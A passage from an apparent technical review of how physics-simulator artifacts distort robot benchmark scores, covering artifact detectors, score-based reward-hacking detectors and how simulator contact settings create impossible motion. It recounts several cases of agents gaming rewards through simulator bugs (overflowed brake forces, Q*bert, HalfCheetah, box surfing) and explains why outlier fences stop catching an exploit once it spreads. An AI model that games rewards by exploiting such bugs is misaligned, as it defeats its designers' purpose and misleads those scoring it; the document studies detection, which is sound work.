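The researchers also replayed each of the 21 failures up to one second before the artifact and then let LingBot-VA take over with the physics unchanged. It succeeded in 10 of them. With the can's speed capped, it succeeded in 15, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.18). Many of these failures could therefore have been successes under the same physics, so the 18 successes under the depenetration limit don't mean that the artifact made all 18 failures inevitable. But only the depenetration limit reduced the can's speed to about 1 m/s, which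 links the speed to the removal of the reported overlap.

The choice of limit hardly mattered up to 1 m/s. Limits of 0.1, 0.5 and 1 m/s rescued 28, 27 and 28 of the 36 failures across the five tasks in which a robot places an object in a thin-walled container or stacks bowls. A limit of 2 m/s rescued 23.

In these reruns, the limit applied to every body until the end of the episode, so it could also have changed what happened at later contacts. For scoring, Zhou and colleagues therefore limited only the thrown object, from 0.1 s before the first artifact to 0.2 s after it. With this shorter limit, 14 of 21 failures on the can task pass, compared with 18 under the longer one. Across all five tasks, 21 of 40 pass, compared with 32. Repeated artifacts may explain part of the gap, because the affected can episodes contain more than two on average and the shorter limit covers only the first and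 any that follow within 0.2 s.

The short limit also turned 10 of 19 flagged successes into failures. Most of the 19 were on the can task, where a can may fly up and fall back into the basket. In the original run, the policy based its next movements on its observations. In the rerun, the robot repeats those movements while the can takes a different path, so they may no longer fit the scene.

As a control, the researchers applied the short limit to 133 episodes without an artifact, starting when the gripper first touched an object. No outcomes changed. This is good evidence that the limit rarely turns a success into a failure, since 123 of the episodes were successes. It is much weaker evidence that the limit doesn't turn failures into successes by luck, because only 10 were failures. Even if the limit changed one failure in five this way, there would be about an 11% chance of seeing no change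 in ten. The control also tests the moment of grasping, whereas the artifacts mostly occur later, when the object is in its container.

### Four ways to score a flagged episode

The artifacts complicate reporting a success rate for the benchmark. Zhou and colleagues compare four rates for LingBot-VA and for HyVLA, a model that turns images and an instruction into robot actions. Over the five tasks, LingBot-VA succeeded in 216 of 260 episodes. Of the 59 flagged episodes, 19 were successes.

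| Score | Treatment of flagged episodes | LingBot-VA | HyVLA | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | Keep the recorded outcome | 83.1% | 90.0% | Every failure after an ejection is the policy's fault |
| Replay | Use the outcome under the short limit | 87.3% | 91.0% | The policy would have chosen the same actions without the ejection |
| Exclusion | Drop the episode | 98.0% | 95.6% | Flagged episodes are as hard as the others |
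| New runs | Run the policy again with the limit always on | 87.1% | 78.4% | The limit changes nothing that the task needs |

The replay rate is the recorded number of successes, plus the failures that pass, minus the successes that fail:

$$\frac{216 + 21 - 10}{260} = 87.3\%.$$

Although 31 of the 59 outcomes changed, the gains and losses largely cancel, so the rate moves by only four points. Its assumption is doubtful because the recorded movements were a response to a can that had been thrown. But it changes the physics of one body for only 0.3 s, and Zhou and colleagues use it as their best estimate.

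Excluding the flagged episodes removes 40 of LingBot-VA's 44 failures, which is why its success rate jumps to 98%. The exclusion assumes that the flagged attempts were otherwise typical, but they may have been better or worse than the rest. An object has to reach its container before the container can eject it, so the flagged episodes don't include attempts in which the robot dropped the object on the way. But clumsy placements might make artifacts more likely, in which case exclusion would remove many of the policy's worst attempts.

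New runs avoid both problems because the policy can react to what happens. But leaving the limit on also affects ordinary contacts. When LingBot-VA had to place various objects in a basket, its success rate fell from 90% to 50% on the same scenes, although only two of those 20 episodes had contained an artifact. If the limit is too small, the engine may fail to separate overlapping bodies at all, according to *Physics defaultMaxDepenetrationVelocity* in the manual for the Unity game engine. This could explain the drop, since objects may then remain partly inside a basket or a gripper.

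Which model ranks higher depends on the score used. HyVLA has the higher success rate as reported and in replay, while LingBot-VA has the higher rate after flagged episodes are excluded and in the new runs. If we assume nothing about how the flagged episodes would have ended, the success rate could be anywhere from 75.8% to 98.5% for LingBot-VA and from 86.0% to 96.0% for HyVLA. These bounds assume that SimuGuard missed no artifact that affected an outcome. Zhou and colleagues report the range and the number of artifacts along with their estimate, which seems right because one figure isn't enough to compare the models. They ask benchmarks to publish less than this, just the number of episodes with an artifact and the success rate without those episodes.

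The correction makes less difference on RoboLab, where removing the estimated share of real artifacts raises one model's score from 28.1% to 28.5% and another's from 8.8% to 9.1%. An artifact can only lower the score in an episode that would otherwise have succeeded, and weak policies have few such episodes.

### How often the flags are right

SimuGuard's accuracy varies widely between benchmarks. On the can task, five robotics engineers separately rated 60 clips in random order, without knowing where each came from, and then settled their disagreements by discussion. They judged 37 of the 40 clips of detected events to be physically implausible, a precision of 92.5%. They judged none of the other 20 clips implausible. Those clips showed either the fastest motion in episodes without an event or candidates that SimuGuard had not confirmed.

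SimuGuard's precision was only 26% on RoboLab and 30% on RoboDojo. The evidence here is also weaker, because a single member of the research team watched the 200 flagged and 200 unflagged episodes. The reviewer answered a different question about each group and so knew which episodes SimuGuard had flagged.

Much of the drop probably occurs because real artifacts are rarer in RoboLab. They appear in about 40% of LingBot-VA's episodes on the can task but in only about 5% of the RoboLab episodes. On RoboLab, SimuGuard wrongly flags about 12% of the clean episodes, so false alarms outnumber the true cases. With the same error rates on the can task, its precision would exceed 80% because real artifacts are more common there.

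The false alarms also follow patterns. On RoboLab, many involve a shelf rack that slides on the table or a piece of fruit that starts the episode overlapping its plate. The reviewer checked 39 such flags and found only 1 real artifact. On RoboDojo, 24 of the 38 checked flags with a reported overlap deeper than 3 mm were real, compared with 8 of the 62 with a shallower overlap. Keeping only the flags with deeper overlaps would raise precision to 65% while retaining 71% of the real artifacts.

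Misses are harder to measure. The reviewer found one in the 200 unflagged episodes, but watched only 100 of RoboLab's roughly 4,000. The miss was among 50 clips that represented 1,904 unflagged episodes of one model, so it corresponds to about 38 missed artifacts. The flagged episodes contain about 200 real artifacts, which gives the 84% recall that Zhou and colleagues report. A second miss in the same 50 clips would have lowered recall to 72%. If the miss rates for both models were at the upper end of their 95% intervals, recall would be below 40%.

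Simpler rules do worse when they flag the same share of RoboLab episodes, 15.9%:

| Rule | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| SimuGuard | 26% | 84% |
| Highest speed | 20% | 65% |
| Largest change of velocity in one step | 19% | 62% |
| Largest penetration depth | 13% | 34% |

SimuGuard has no large advantage over a well-chosen speed limit. On the reviewed episodes, the best speed limit had an F1 score, a combined measure of precision and recall, of 41, against 39 for SimuGuard. This comparison favours the speed limit, because the researchers tuned it on the same episodes they used to score it, whereas they had fixed SimuGuard's thresholds beforehand. A round-number limit does much worse. For example, a limit of 1 m/s flags 43% of all episodes with a precision of 10%.

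A precision of 26% can still be useful for an audit, because a person who reviews only the flagged RoboLab episodes watches 764 videos instead of 4,800. Counting every flag as an artifact without checking would be a mistake, because most flags are false positives.

### Objects stuck to an open gripper

SimuGuard missed only one case, in which a remote control stuck to the robot's open gripper. Its first stage requires a sudden change of velocity, but a stuck object moves as smoothly as the gripper carrying it. In other RoboLab episodes, a plate rises 10 cm with one finger of a fully open gripper, and a drill hangs from a finger beyond the edge of the table.

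A real plate would fall because a finger can push on it but can't pull it. If the finger touches the plate's side and nothing presses from the other side, any push would drive the plate away. A plate that stays beside the finger must therefore be receiving almost no push, so there is almost no friction to hold it up. But an object can hang from a single finger by a handle or lie on top of it, so contact with only one finger is not enough to prove an error.

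Zhou and colleagues added a separate rule for these cases. It flags an episode if, half a second after the gripper opens, the object touches only the fingers and then moves at least 10 cm with them within two seconds. The rule flagged 179 of the 4,800 RoboLab episodes (3.7%), and only 45 of these also contained a sudden motion that SimuGuard had flagged. The researchers checked 20 clips, and 10 showed an object sticking to the gripper or passing through it. The other 10 were normal, including five in which the robot was packing items into a bin.

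The researchers wrote the rule with the missed remote control in mind, so catching that episode doesn't show how well the rule finds others. They have not fixed the cause. Only five of the 179 flagged episodes were successes. An object stuck to the hand usually hinders a robot that has to put it down, although it might help a policy rewarded for lifting.

### Repeating successes with different numerics

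Most of these artifacts hurt the policies' performance. The audit also tested trained models with fixed weights, and the artifacts hurt RoboTwin's scripted demonstrations too. Of the 16 failed can demonstrations with an artifact, 13 passed with the depenetration limit applied. The study therefore shows how to detect impossible motion, but it isn't evidence that a policy learned to exploit it.

A learned exploit would more likely appear among the successes. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, warns that reinforcement learning can favour policies that exploit overlaps, spurious impulses, or contacts that stick when they should slide. It recommends replaying a sample of accepted trajectories with a smaller time step, tighter solver tolerances or slightly different contact parameters, and discarding behaviours that no longer succeed. The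 survey advises doing this before producing a large training dataset, because an unnoticed artifact would end up in thousands of examples.

The test needs no contact log and no thresholds for speed or overlap, and it works with any engine whose settings the user can change. Its weakness is that motion with many contacts also diverges when the simulation has no fault. If a smaller time step moves a grasp by a fraction of a millimetre, the object hangs slightly differently in the hand, touches the basket at another point and may roll the other way. A replay that repeats the old motor commands can't correct for this.

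Zhou and colleagues replayed all 260 LingBot-VA episodes from the five tasks in an engine with one corrected constant in its collision detection. The correction also slightly changed ordinary grasps, so every replay drifted from its recording at some point. Of the 197 successes without an artifact, 27 (14%) failed in the replay, as did nine of the 19 successes with an artifact. As a filter, this replay would have discarded 36 successes, only a quarter of which contained an artifact, and kept more than half of the successes that did contain one. A smaller time step might give different numbers, and *Physical AI* reports no error rates for its test.

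Two changes would make the test more informative. The policy should run live so that it can respond when an object moves differently. As with the humanoids playing tag, the comparison also needs a control, such as moving the object's starting position by a tenth of a millimetre. If success falls from 95% to 85% in both conditions, ordinary sensitivity is enough to explain the drop. If it falls to 10% only with the smaller step, the behaviour probably depended on a numerical error.

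Some exploits would pass even then. Box surfing in hide-and-seek didn't depend on the step length, and an exploit that presses two bodies together could become stronger with a shorter step.

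## Judging a run by its score, and what that misses

The methods above need recorded states or a simulator that can repeat the episode. Often only scores are available, because a long training run saved one number per episode or a published table contains nothing else. A performance-bound check uses only the score and flags an episode when it falls outside some range, regardless of how the agent reached that score.

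The range of plausible scores can come from physics. No runner can finish in less time than the distance divided by its top speed, so a faster time means there is an error in the run or in the assumed top speed. More often the range comes from earlier scores, and a score outside it is unusual but not necessarily impossible.

### Physical limits

Suppose an agent with a top speed of 4 m/s has to reach a goal 40 m away. Even in a straight line, this takes at least 10 s. Walls block the direct path, and the shortest legal route is 60 m long, which takes at least 15 s. An agent that slips through one of the walls can cover only 48 m and arrive after 12 s. No legal run is that fast, but a check that only flags times under 10 s would miss it.

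| Route | Length | Time at 4 m/s | Time at 3 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line to the goal | 40 m | 10 s | 13.3 s |
| Shortcut through one wall | 48 m | 12 s | 16 s |
| Shortest legal route | 60 m | 15 s | 20 s |

A tighter limit of 15 s, based on the shortest legal route, would flag the 12 s run. Calculating this limit requires a map, as the reachability test does, but the check still needs no log of positions. However, it would miss a slower agent that averages 3 m/s and goes through the wall in 16 s, even though that is 4 s faster than the legal route would take at the same speed. Because the shortcut is 80% as long as the legal route, the check catches it only if the agent averages more than 80% of its top speed.

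Checking a score against physical limits works best when the exploit pushes the score itself past a limit. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a public list to which anyone can submit cases, includes an evolved creature that had to cling to a ceiling and was scored on its average height during the run. It found a bug in the physics engine and snapped out of bounds. The list's one-line entry doesn't give the height, but if the ceiling were 5 m up, an average of 6 m would be impossible, and the score would be enough to show it without a log. However, a creature that spent nine tenths of the run at 2 m and the last tenth at 20 m would average 3.8 m, which is below the ceiling, so the score would hide the escape.

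For many tasks, nobody knows the highest score that is physically possible. The top speed of a simulated walker, for example, depends on its motors, its gait and the energy it loses at each footfall. A bound calculated from motor power alone will be far above any speed the walker can reach.

In hide-and-seek, the limits on the score are known, but they don't help detect impossible motion. After their release, seekers gain or lose one point in each of 144 time steps, so their score lies between −144 and 144, apart from the penalty for leaving the play area. *Specification Gaming Examples* mentions seekers that ran at a wall with a ramp at the right angle and launched themselves upward. A seeker that flies into a fort this way and sees the hiders earns the same points as one that enters through an open door.

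### Perfect scores

Some exploits earn the best score the task allows. A clear example is the evolved aircraft brake that Robert Feldt described in 1998. According to Lehman and colleagues, the evolved programs controlled the pressure that slows a cable hooked by a landing aircraft. Feldt wanted a smooth stop, so the score penalised large forces on the aircraft, the cable and the pilot. Some programs produced a force so large that the number overflowed and the simulator recorded zero, much as a 16-bit counter holds values up to 65,535 and returns to 0 at 65,536. Zero force counted as the gentlest possible landing, so these programs received perfect scores.

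No upper limit on the score can exclude such a program, because a perfect landing is the goal of the task, but a calculation from the aircraft's states could. If a 10-tonne aircraft slows from 60 m/s to rest within 100 m, the average braking force must be 180 kN, so a recorded force of zero is inconsistent with that motion. If the aircraft didn't slow down, its final speed shows that the landing failed.

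The timing of the scores did raise suspicion. Feldt had expected the problem to take many generations, but nearly perfect programs appeared almost at once. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, since an easy problem would produce the same curve, but it was enough to make him look at the simulator.

The stalled cars in Lu and colleagues' traffic model show the same weakness in a different kind of score. The speed rating is a negative sum of penalties, so a stationary car gets the best possible rating. The researchers measured how much this rating changed when they steered the agents towards a better one.

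Suppose ten cars drive at 10 m/s, the penalty is proportional to speed, and a user asks for slower driving. The total penalty falls by 10% if every car slows to 9 m/s, or if one car stops and the other nine keep their speed. The measured response is the same in both cases, but only the first is what the user wanted. In the early version of the model, the stalling inflated the measured response to speed control. Lu and colleagues conclude that such measurements need to be accompanied by measures of physical plausibility, and report that their final version responds to speed and acceleration control without the stalling.

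### Fences drawn from earlier scores

Where no useful physical limit exists, one can draw a fence around the scores of earlier episodes. The mean and standard deviation are a poor basis for it, because a few extreme scores distort both. The median rule uses the median *m* and the median absolute deviation, or MAD, which is the median distance of the scores from *m*. It flags a score *s* if

$$|s - m| > 3\,\mathrm{MAD}.$$

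The quartile rule uses the scores $Q_1$ and $Q_3$ that cut off the lowest and the highest quarter, and the distance between them, called the interquartile range or IQR. It flags a score if

$$s > Q_3 + 3\,\mathrm{IQR} \qquad\text{or}\qquad s < Q_1 - 3\,\mathrm{IQR}.$$

The two formulas give very different limits, although both contain a 3. If the scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, half of them lie within 0.674σ of the median. The MAD is therefore 0.674σ, and the median rule's limits are 3 × 0.674σ = 2.02σ from the median. The quartiles are 0.674σ either side of the median, so the IQR is 1.349σ and the fence is 0.674σ + 3 × 1.349σ = 4.72σ from the median.

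| | Median rule | Quartile rule |
|---|---|---|
| Distance of the limits from the median | 2.02σ | 4.72σ |
| Share of normal scores flagged | 4.3%, or 1 in 23 | 0.00023%, or 1 in 430,000 |
| Upper limit if the quartiles are 4,000 and 5,000 | 6,000 | 8,000 |

In ten thousand episodes with no errors, the median rule would raise about 430 false alarms and the quartile rule would probably raise none, so anyone who reports using "robust statistics with a factor of three" should also say which rule they used.

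In Gymnasium's HalfCheetah task, a flat, two-legged robot is rewarded at each action with its forward speed in metres per second, minus a small penalty for motor effort. An episode has 1,000 actions of 50 ms, so a score of 5,000 means an average speed of about 5 m/s for 50 seconds. If a contact error throws the robot forward at 30 m/s for one of those seconds, it covers 275 m instead of 250 m and scores 5,500. The episode still passes both rules, although the robot briefly moved at six times its normal speed, because one second barely changes a 50-second average.

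Scores that only record success or failure make the fence erratic. LingBot-VA succeeded in 216 of its 260 RoboTwin episodes on the five tasks, so both quartiles equal 1, the IQR is zero, and the quartile rule flags all 44 failures. As it happens, SimuGuard detected an artifact in 40 of those failures, but it also detected one in 19 successes, which the rule doesn't flag. Measured against SimuGuard's detections, the rule has a precision of 91% and a recall of 68%.

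This good result depends entirely on the success rate. On RoboLab, one model succeeded 28.1% of the time. The quartiles of its scores are 0 and 1, so the fence runs from −3 to 4 and no episode can fall outside it. Another model succeeded in 8.8% of episodes, so both quartiles are 0 and the rule flags every success and no failures.

### A published detector and its figures

Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) built and tested a detector of this kind in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*. Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way that defeats the designer's purpose. The paper divides it into six categories, each with its own detector. One category, "exploitation patterns", covers bugs and edge cases of the environment, including physics glitches.

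The detector for these bugs doesn't read positions, velocities or contacts. It keeps limits by the median rule and flags scores by the quartile rule, but the description doesn't explain how the two rules are related.

The tests covered 15 environments, including the MuJoCo walkers HalfCheetah, Walker2d, Hopper and Ant, and five learning algorithms. Three experts labelled 2,156 of the 15,247 episodes and found reward hacking in 21.3% of those they labelled. On the labelled episodes, the detector for exploitation patterns had a precision of 0.751 and a recall of 0.798.

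These figures rest on too few cases to show that reading the scores is nearly enough. The 21.3% amount to 459 episodes, and the three largest categories account for 89.7% of those, which leaves about 47 for exploitation patterns, reward tampering, and wireheading (an agent interfering with its own reward signal) combined. If a third of these were exploitation patterns, there would be about 16, and one more miss would lower the recall by six points. Finding 13 of 16 is compatible with a true recall anywhere from 57% to 93%.

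The recall of 0.798 is also hard to get from so small a group, because no whole number of hits out of 47 or fewer rounds to that value. The smallest group that could produce it has 84 cases, of which the detector would find 67. Perhaps the figure is an average over several test splits, or an episode can count in more than one category.

The precision doesn't show which rule was used either. Even if all 47 episodes belonged to this category, a precision of 0.751 would mean about 13 false alarms. If the scores were normally distributed, the median rule would raise about 90 false alarms among the other episodes, and the quartile rule would raise none. But real scores are seldom normal, so either rule might produce 13.

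Shihab and colleagues also measured how much each detector contributes. All six together reach an F1 score of 0.800. Without the detector for exploitation patterns, F1 falls to 0.789 and recall falls from 0.817 to 0.811, or by about three of the 459 episodes. If that detector really finds four out of five exploits, the others must find most of the same episodes.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
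|---|---|---|---|
| All six detectors | 0.784 | 0.817 | 0.800 |
| Without the detector for exploitation patterns | 0.768 | 0.811 | 0.789 |
| Detector for exploitation patterns, on its own category | 0.751 | 0.798 | 0.774 |
| LSTM autoencoder | 0.724 | 0.671 | 0.696 |
| Isolation forest | 0.701 | 0.645 | 0.672 |
| One-class SVM | 0.687 | 0.623 | 0.653 |
| Random forest | 0.612 | 0.589 | 0.600 |
| Threshold on the ratio of scores | 0.423 | 0.651 | 0.514 |

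The baselines in the lower rows are general methods for finding outliers or classifying episodes. None of them is a state check, so the comparison doesn't show whether velocities or contacts would reveal more than scores do. The strongest baseline, the LSTM autoencoder, is a network trained to compress and reconstruct normal episodes. It flags episodes that it reconstructs badly. The paper describes the autoencoder's training data as the 2,156 labelled episodes without hacking, but 2,156 is the total number of labelled episodes, and a fifth of those contain hacking. Either the description is wrong, or the baseline was trained to treat hacking as normal.

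Other figures in the paper are also inconsistent. Fifteen environments, five algorithms and ten random seeds make 750 training runs, so 15,247 episodes are about 20 per run. Yet hacking reportedly emerged between episodes 200 and 800, which is possible only if the researchers kept a small sample of each run. The combined detector's area under the ROC curve, a measure of how well a detector ranks bad episodes above good ones, is 0.808 in the tables but 0.863 in a figure. The lower value is also the plain average of the six separate detectors' values.

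*Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) replaced the July 2025 version in January 2026, with a new title and a new method, the Evaluator Stress Test. To find scores that depend on the wrong things, the test makes controlled changes that should not matter to the intended goal, checks that the task still means the same, and measures how the score changes. For example, a walker that scores well because of its good gait should keep most of its score after a tiny change to the contact settings. If the score drops sharply, it probably depended on a bug.

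This is similar to rerunning successful episodes with different numerics, and it has the same difficulty with behaviour that involves many contacts. It also requires someone to run the changed episodes, so it is no longer a performance-bound check.

The revision reports a precision of 78.4% and a recall of 81.7% for the Evaluator Stress Test, the same overall figures that the first version reported for the six detectors. A new method is very unlikely to match both figures to the decimal by chance, so it is unclear which method they describe. The two fence rules are safe to use because anyone can calculate what they do. The accuracy figures, including the 0.751 and 0.798, are better treated as unconfirmed until someone else reruns the detectors on the labelled episodes.

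### When the exploit becomes normal

If an outlier limit is recalculated during training, it changes with the scores it is used to check. Suppose episodes without an exploit have quartiles of 4,000 and 5,000, and episodes with the exploit score 9,000. While the exploit is rare, the quartile rule's limit is 5,000 + 3 × 1,000 = 8,000, which catches it. Once more than a quarter of all episodes use the exploit, the upper quartile rises to 9,000. The lower quartile is still near 4,000, so the limit rises to about 9,000 + 3 × 5,000 = 24,000 and the rule misses the exploit.

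The rule fails well before that point. If the honest scores are normally distributed and every exploiting episode earns exactly 9,000, the limits move as follows:

| Share of exploiting episodes | Upper limit, median rule | Upper limit, quartile rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6,000 | 8,000 |
| 10% | 6,300 | 8,700 |
| 20% | 6,800 | 10,100 |
| 30% | 7,700 | 23,300 |
| 40% | 9,500 | 23,000 |
| 80% | 9,000 | 9,000 |

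The quartile rule stops detecting the exploit when about 13% of episodes use it, and the median rule at about 38%. At 30%, the quartile limit is a little below 24,000 because the lower quartile has also risen. At 80%, most scores are 9,000 and both measures of spread are zero, so both rules flag every episode that doesn't use the exploit as an outlier.

Fixing the limits early in training, before any exploit has appeared, avoids this, but ordinary progress then gets flagged. A walker that still falls after a few steps might have score quartiles of 200 and 400, which puts the upper limit at 1,000. Once it learns to walk and scores 3,000, it exceeds the limit in every episode. Shihab and colleagues adjust their thresholds on the initial phase of training, so their detector could make this error.

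Comparing scores with a moving window of recent episodes avoids flagging normal progress, but it also misses an exploit that spreads slowly. Shihab and colleagues report that 67% of hacking emerged gradually, over 200 episodes or more, and 24% appeared within 10 to 20 episodes. If those shares are roughly right, a moving window is suited to sudden hacking, which is the less common kind.

Suspicious scores are easier to spot when runs are compared at the same stage of training. If ten runs with different random seeds reach 5,000 after a million steps and an eleventh reaches 9,000, general training progress can't explain the difference. The eleventh may have found a better gait or exploited a bug, so someone still has to inspect the run. This comparison fails when the exploit is so easy to find that all eleven runs use it.

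### Where a score check helps

Checking a run by its score takes very little storage. One 8-byte score for each of the 380 million episodes that preceded box surfing takes about 3 GB, while logging 100 numbers at each of the 240 time steps of every episode would take about 73 TB. A score check also works on old experiments and on simulators whose internals are closed.

Judging a run by its score works well for exposing gross exploits. *Specification Gaming Examples* describes an evolved agent that triggered a bug in the Atari game *Q\*bert*. The bug kept the game from advancing to the second round while the platforms blinked and the agent collected close to a million points. Any threshold based on scores from ordinary play would flag this run. A bug in a physics simulator can raise the score just as much when the score is a speed or a distance.

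A case from MuJoCo seems to be of this kind, although it is less simple. In *On the Importance of Hyperparameter Optimization for Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Zhang and colleagues used software to tune model-based agents, which learn to predict the effects of their actions and plan with those predictions. The software searched for good values for settings such as how many steps ahead the agent plans. The list of examples includes the result on HalfCheetah under the title "Half Cheetah spinning", and describes an agent that exploited the reward for forward velocity until it caused an overflow error.

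Nathan Lambert, one of the researchers, wrote about the tuned agent in *Setting ourselves up for exploitation* on Interconnects, where he shows a video of it and calls its behaviour "quite a flashy solution". Neither account gives a score, so we can only infer what a check would have detected.

If the robot had covered 500 m instead of 250 m, it would have scored about 10,000, and both fences from the earlier example would have flagged it. An overflow can spoil this. Each action earns the distance covered divided by 0.05 s, so the forward rewards of an episode add up to 20 times the distance between the robot's first and last position, whatever happened in between:

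$$\sum_{k} \frac{x_{k+1} - x_k}{0.05} = 20\,(x_{\text{end}} - x_{\text{start}}).$$

A severe simulator failure can leave an ordinary score. Suppose the robot has travelled 400 m when its simulation diverges, and MuJoCo resets it to the starting position. The reset counts as 400 m of backward motion and cancels the 8,000 points earned so far. If the robot then runs another 250 m, the episode ends with a score of 5,000, which looks normal. If an overflow produces a NaN, the whole score becomes NaN, and a simple check for scores above a limit misses it.

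Storing the highest and lowest single-action rewards along with the total would solve most of this. A reset from 400 m produces a reward of about −8,000 for one action, and the one-second launch at 30 m/s produces rewards of 30, where 5 is normal. On HalfCheetah, the reward for an action is a speed, so checking these rewards amounts to checking velocity, and the extra values would add nothing in a task that rewards only the final outcome.

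Tuning makes exploits more likely to survive. If the software tries 100 settings and keeps the one with the highest score, a single run that exploits a high-scoring bug can determine which setting is kept. Even without an automatic check for impossible states, it helps to watch the highest-scoring run before trusting it. For model-based agents, the score the agent predicted can also be compared with the score it received. *Specification Gaming Examples* notes that planners tend to choose plans that pass through the parts of the world they model worst. An agent that exploits only errors in its own model will score much lower than it predicted, but this comparison may miss an agent that exploits a simulator bug, because that agent does receive the points.

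### Detectors that learn from behaviour or video

A detector can learn what normal behaviour looks like, which is a middle course between reading one score and testing every state. Shihab and colleagues include one that estimates the probability of each action given the previous two, and flags episodes whose actions are unusually improbable. It needs the actions but no masses, shapes or forces. Its reported F1 score of 0.794 is similar to that of the score-based detector, and the same reservations apply.

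In an earlier attempt, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt judged whole policies. They trained agents on flawed rewards in traffic control, pandemic policy, blood-glucose control and the Atari game *River Raid*. More capable agents often earned more of the flawed reward and less of the true one, so the score could rise while behaviour worsened. The researchers then set a task in which a detector receives a trusted policy and an unknown one, and must decide whether the unknown one has gone wrong.

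The baseline detectors let the unknown policy act and compare, state by state, the probabilities that it and a second policy assign to the possible actions. The average difference, or its range, measures suspicion. Each baseline had at least one task on which the area under its ROC curve was below 60%, where guessing gives 50%. These results are now mainly of historical interest, but the task still illustrates what comparing actions can detect. The comparison could reveal a walker that has started to twitch, but not a simulator that responds wrongly to normal actions. For example, when the can shot out of the basket in RoboTwin, LingBot-VA had only let go of it.

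Detectors trained on normal episodes have the same problem as the fences, which is that someone has to choose a threshold. The LSTM autoencoder flags any episode whose reconstruction error exceeds the 90th percentile, so by design it will flag about 10% of normal episodes. When exploits are rare, most of its flags will be false alarms, as SimuGuard's were on RoboLab.

When logs are missing, video can be used instead, because watching it requires no access to the engine. *Runtime Failure Hunting for Physics Engine Based Software Systems* compares several automatic approaches, including deep learning, prompting techniques and large multimodal models, which process images along with text. The researchers released their material as PhysiXFails. The study concerns bugs in applications, so high accuracy there would not necessarily carry over to training runs.

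This approach suits some failures well. Gravity violations, the largest class in that study, can leave an object hanging in mid-air for many frames. The approach also suits a case in *Specification Gaming Examples*, where a walker in the Box2D engine clipped one leg into the other and slid along the ground on spurious forces. Its distance might have looked like a mediocre runner's, but anyone watching can see that it isn't taking steps.

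Other failures are hard to see on video because they are too quick, too small or hidden. At 30 frames per second, a can moving at 22 m/s travels 73 cm between frames and may leave the picture before a second frame shows it in flight. If an image 640 pixels wide covers two metres of table, each pixel spans about 3 mm, so an overlap of 2 mm is invisible. A bottle that starts 37.7 mm below the floor's surface is large enough to see, but the floor hides the part that would reveal the error.

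## How the design of the simulator changes the number of impossible states

The people who configure a simulator can make many impossible states rarer before anyone searches the logs for them. *Physical AI* lists the time step, the collision shapes, the solver's tolerance and the softness of contacts among the choices that determine which artifacts an optimiser can find. Changing any of these has drawbacks, usually more computing time or less realistic ordinary contacts. Some common remedies also make flaws harder to notice without removing them.

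### How quickly an overlap disappears

Most robot simulators advance in steps and check for collisions once per step. An engine could instead predict each collision and stop at the moment it happens, but *Contact Models in Robotics* (Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues, 2023) describes this as intractable in complex scenes. The paper explains that advancing in steps makes some overlap unavoidable unless the engine keeps projecting bodies back to positions where they don't overlap, which takes a lot of computation because it requires extra collision detection.

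What the designer can choose is how fast the engine removes an overlap. A common method, the Baumgarte correction, adds a separating velocity proportional to the depth. If the engine tries to remove a fraction β of an overlap of depth *d* in each step of length *h*, the bodies separate at

$$v = \beta\,\frac{d}{h}.$$

If the simulator corrects a fraction β of an overlap in each step, a 2 cm overlap and a 4 ms step give a correction velocity of 5 m/s at β = 1 and 0.5 m/s at β = 0.1. With β = 0.1, about a third of the overlap remains after ten steps.

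Zhou and colleagues measured this removal without a robot. They placed RoboTwin's 10 g can in its 0.5 kg basket at 300 poses near the one recorded just before the can flew off at 22 m/s. The can started at rest in a random orientation, and in 288 of these poses it overlapped the basket by at least 5 mm. PhysX and MuJoCo then simulated half a second from each pose, with the same shapes, masses and 4 ms time step. They counted a can as thrown if it reached 1 m/s and ended up at least 4 cm away.

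| Engine and setting | Cans thrown | Exit speed | Distance | Overlap divided by exit speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhysX, RoboTwin's settings | 91% | 8.77 m/s | 155 cm | 2.6 ms |
| PhysX, 100 g can | 90% | 6.86 m/s | 73 cm | 3.3 ms |
| PhysX, more solver iterations | 90% | 16.78 m/s | 200 cm | 1.4 ms |
| PhysX, depenetration at most 1 m/s | 65% | 1.36 m/s | 10 cm | 16.5 ms |
| PhysX, depenetration at most 0.1 m/s | 0% | 0.14 m/s | 3.7 cm | 169 ms |
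| MuJoCo, default time constant of 20 ms | 5% | 0.56 m/s | 2.8 cm | 38.6 ms |
| MuJoCo, time constant of 8 ms | 42% | 1.99 m/s | 3.8 cm | 10.6 ms |

The last column shows that the can's speed can exceed the value the formula gives with β = 1. Under RoboTwin's settings, the can left about one and a half times as fast as needed to clear the overlap in one 4 ms step. With more solver iterations, it left almost three times as fast as needed. Extra iterations normally bring the contact forces closer to the solution of the engine's equations, but that doesn't help when the equations require removing a deep overlap at once.

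The settings matter at least as much as the choice of engine. PhysX threw no cans with the strictest limit, while MuJoCo threw 42% with stiff contacts. Those were the stiffest contacts MuJoCo accepts at this step length, because it rejects time constants shorter than two steps. With that check disabled, the scene diverged at time constants of 4 ms and 1 ms. Bullet, another engine, pushed the can out of a 20 mm overlap at 1.02 m/s by default and at 10.22 m/s with its error correction raised to 0.8.

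The depth of the overlap also affects exit speed. Under RoboTwin's settings, the median exit speed was 0.13 m/s for overlaps below 10 mm and 9.4 m/s for deeper ones. Ordinary contacts are shallow, so someone could use these settings for a long time without seeing anything wrong.

Soft contacts throw fewer objects because they let bodies sink into each other. In a simple spring model, the resting depth grows with the square of the time constant, so an object rests about six times as deep with MuJoCo's default contact as with an 8 ms time constant. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey, mentions a test that dropped the humanoid robot Atlas onto a floor. The Dojo engine, which solves a hard-contact problem, kept the robot above the floor, while MuJoCo let it overlap the floor by tens of millimetres. The survey nevertheless warns against comparing published penetration figures. Contacts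 under load always overlap in a model like MuJoCo's, so the depth partly reflects the chosen softness.

Soft (compliant) contacts also give the contact forces a unique solution, as Le Lidec and colleagues explain. With rigid contacts, the weight of a rigid four-legged table can be divided among its legs in infinitely many ways that produce the same motion.

### One constant in the collision detector

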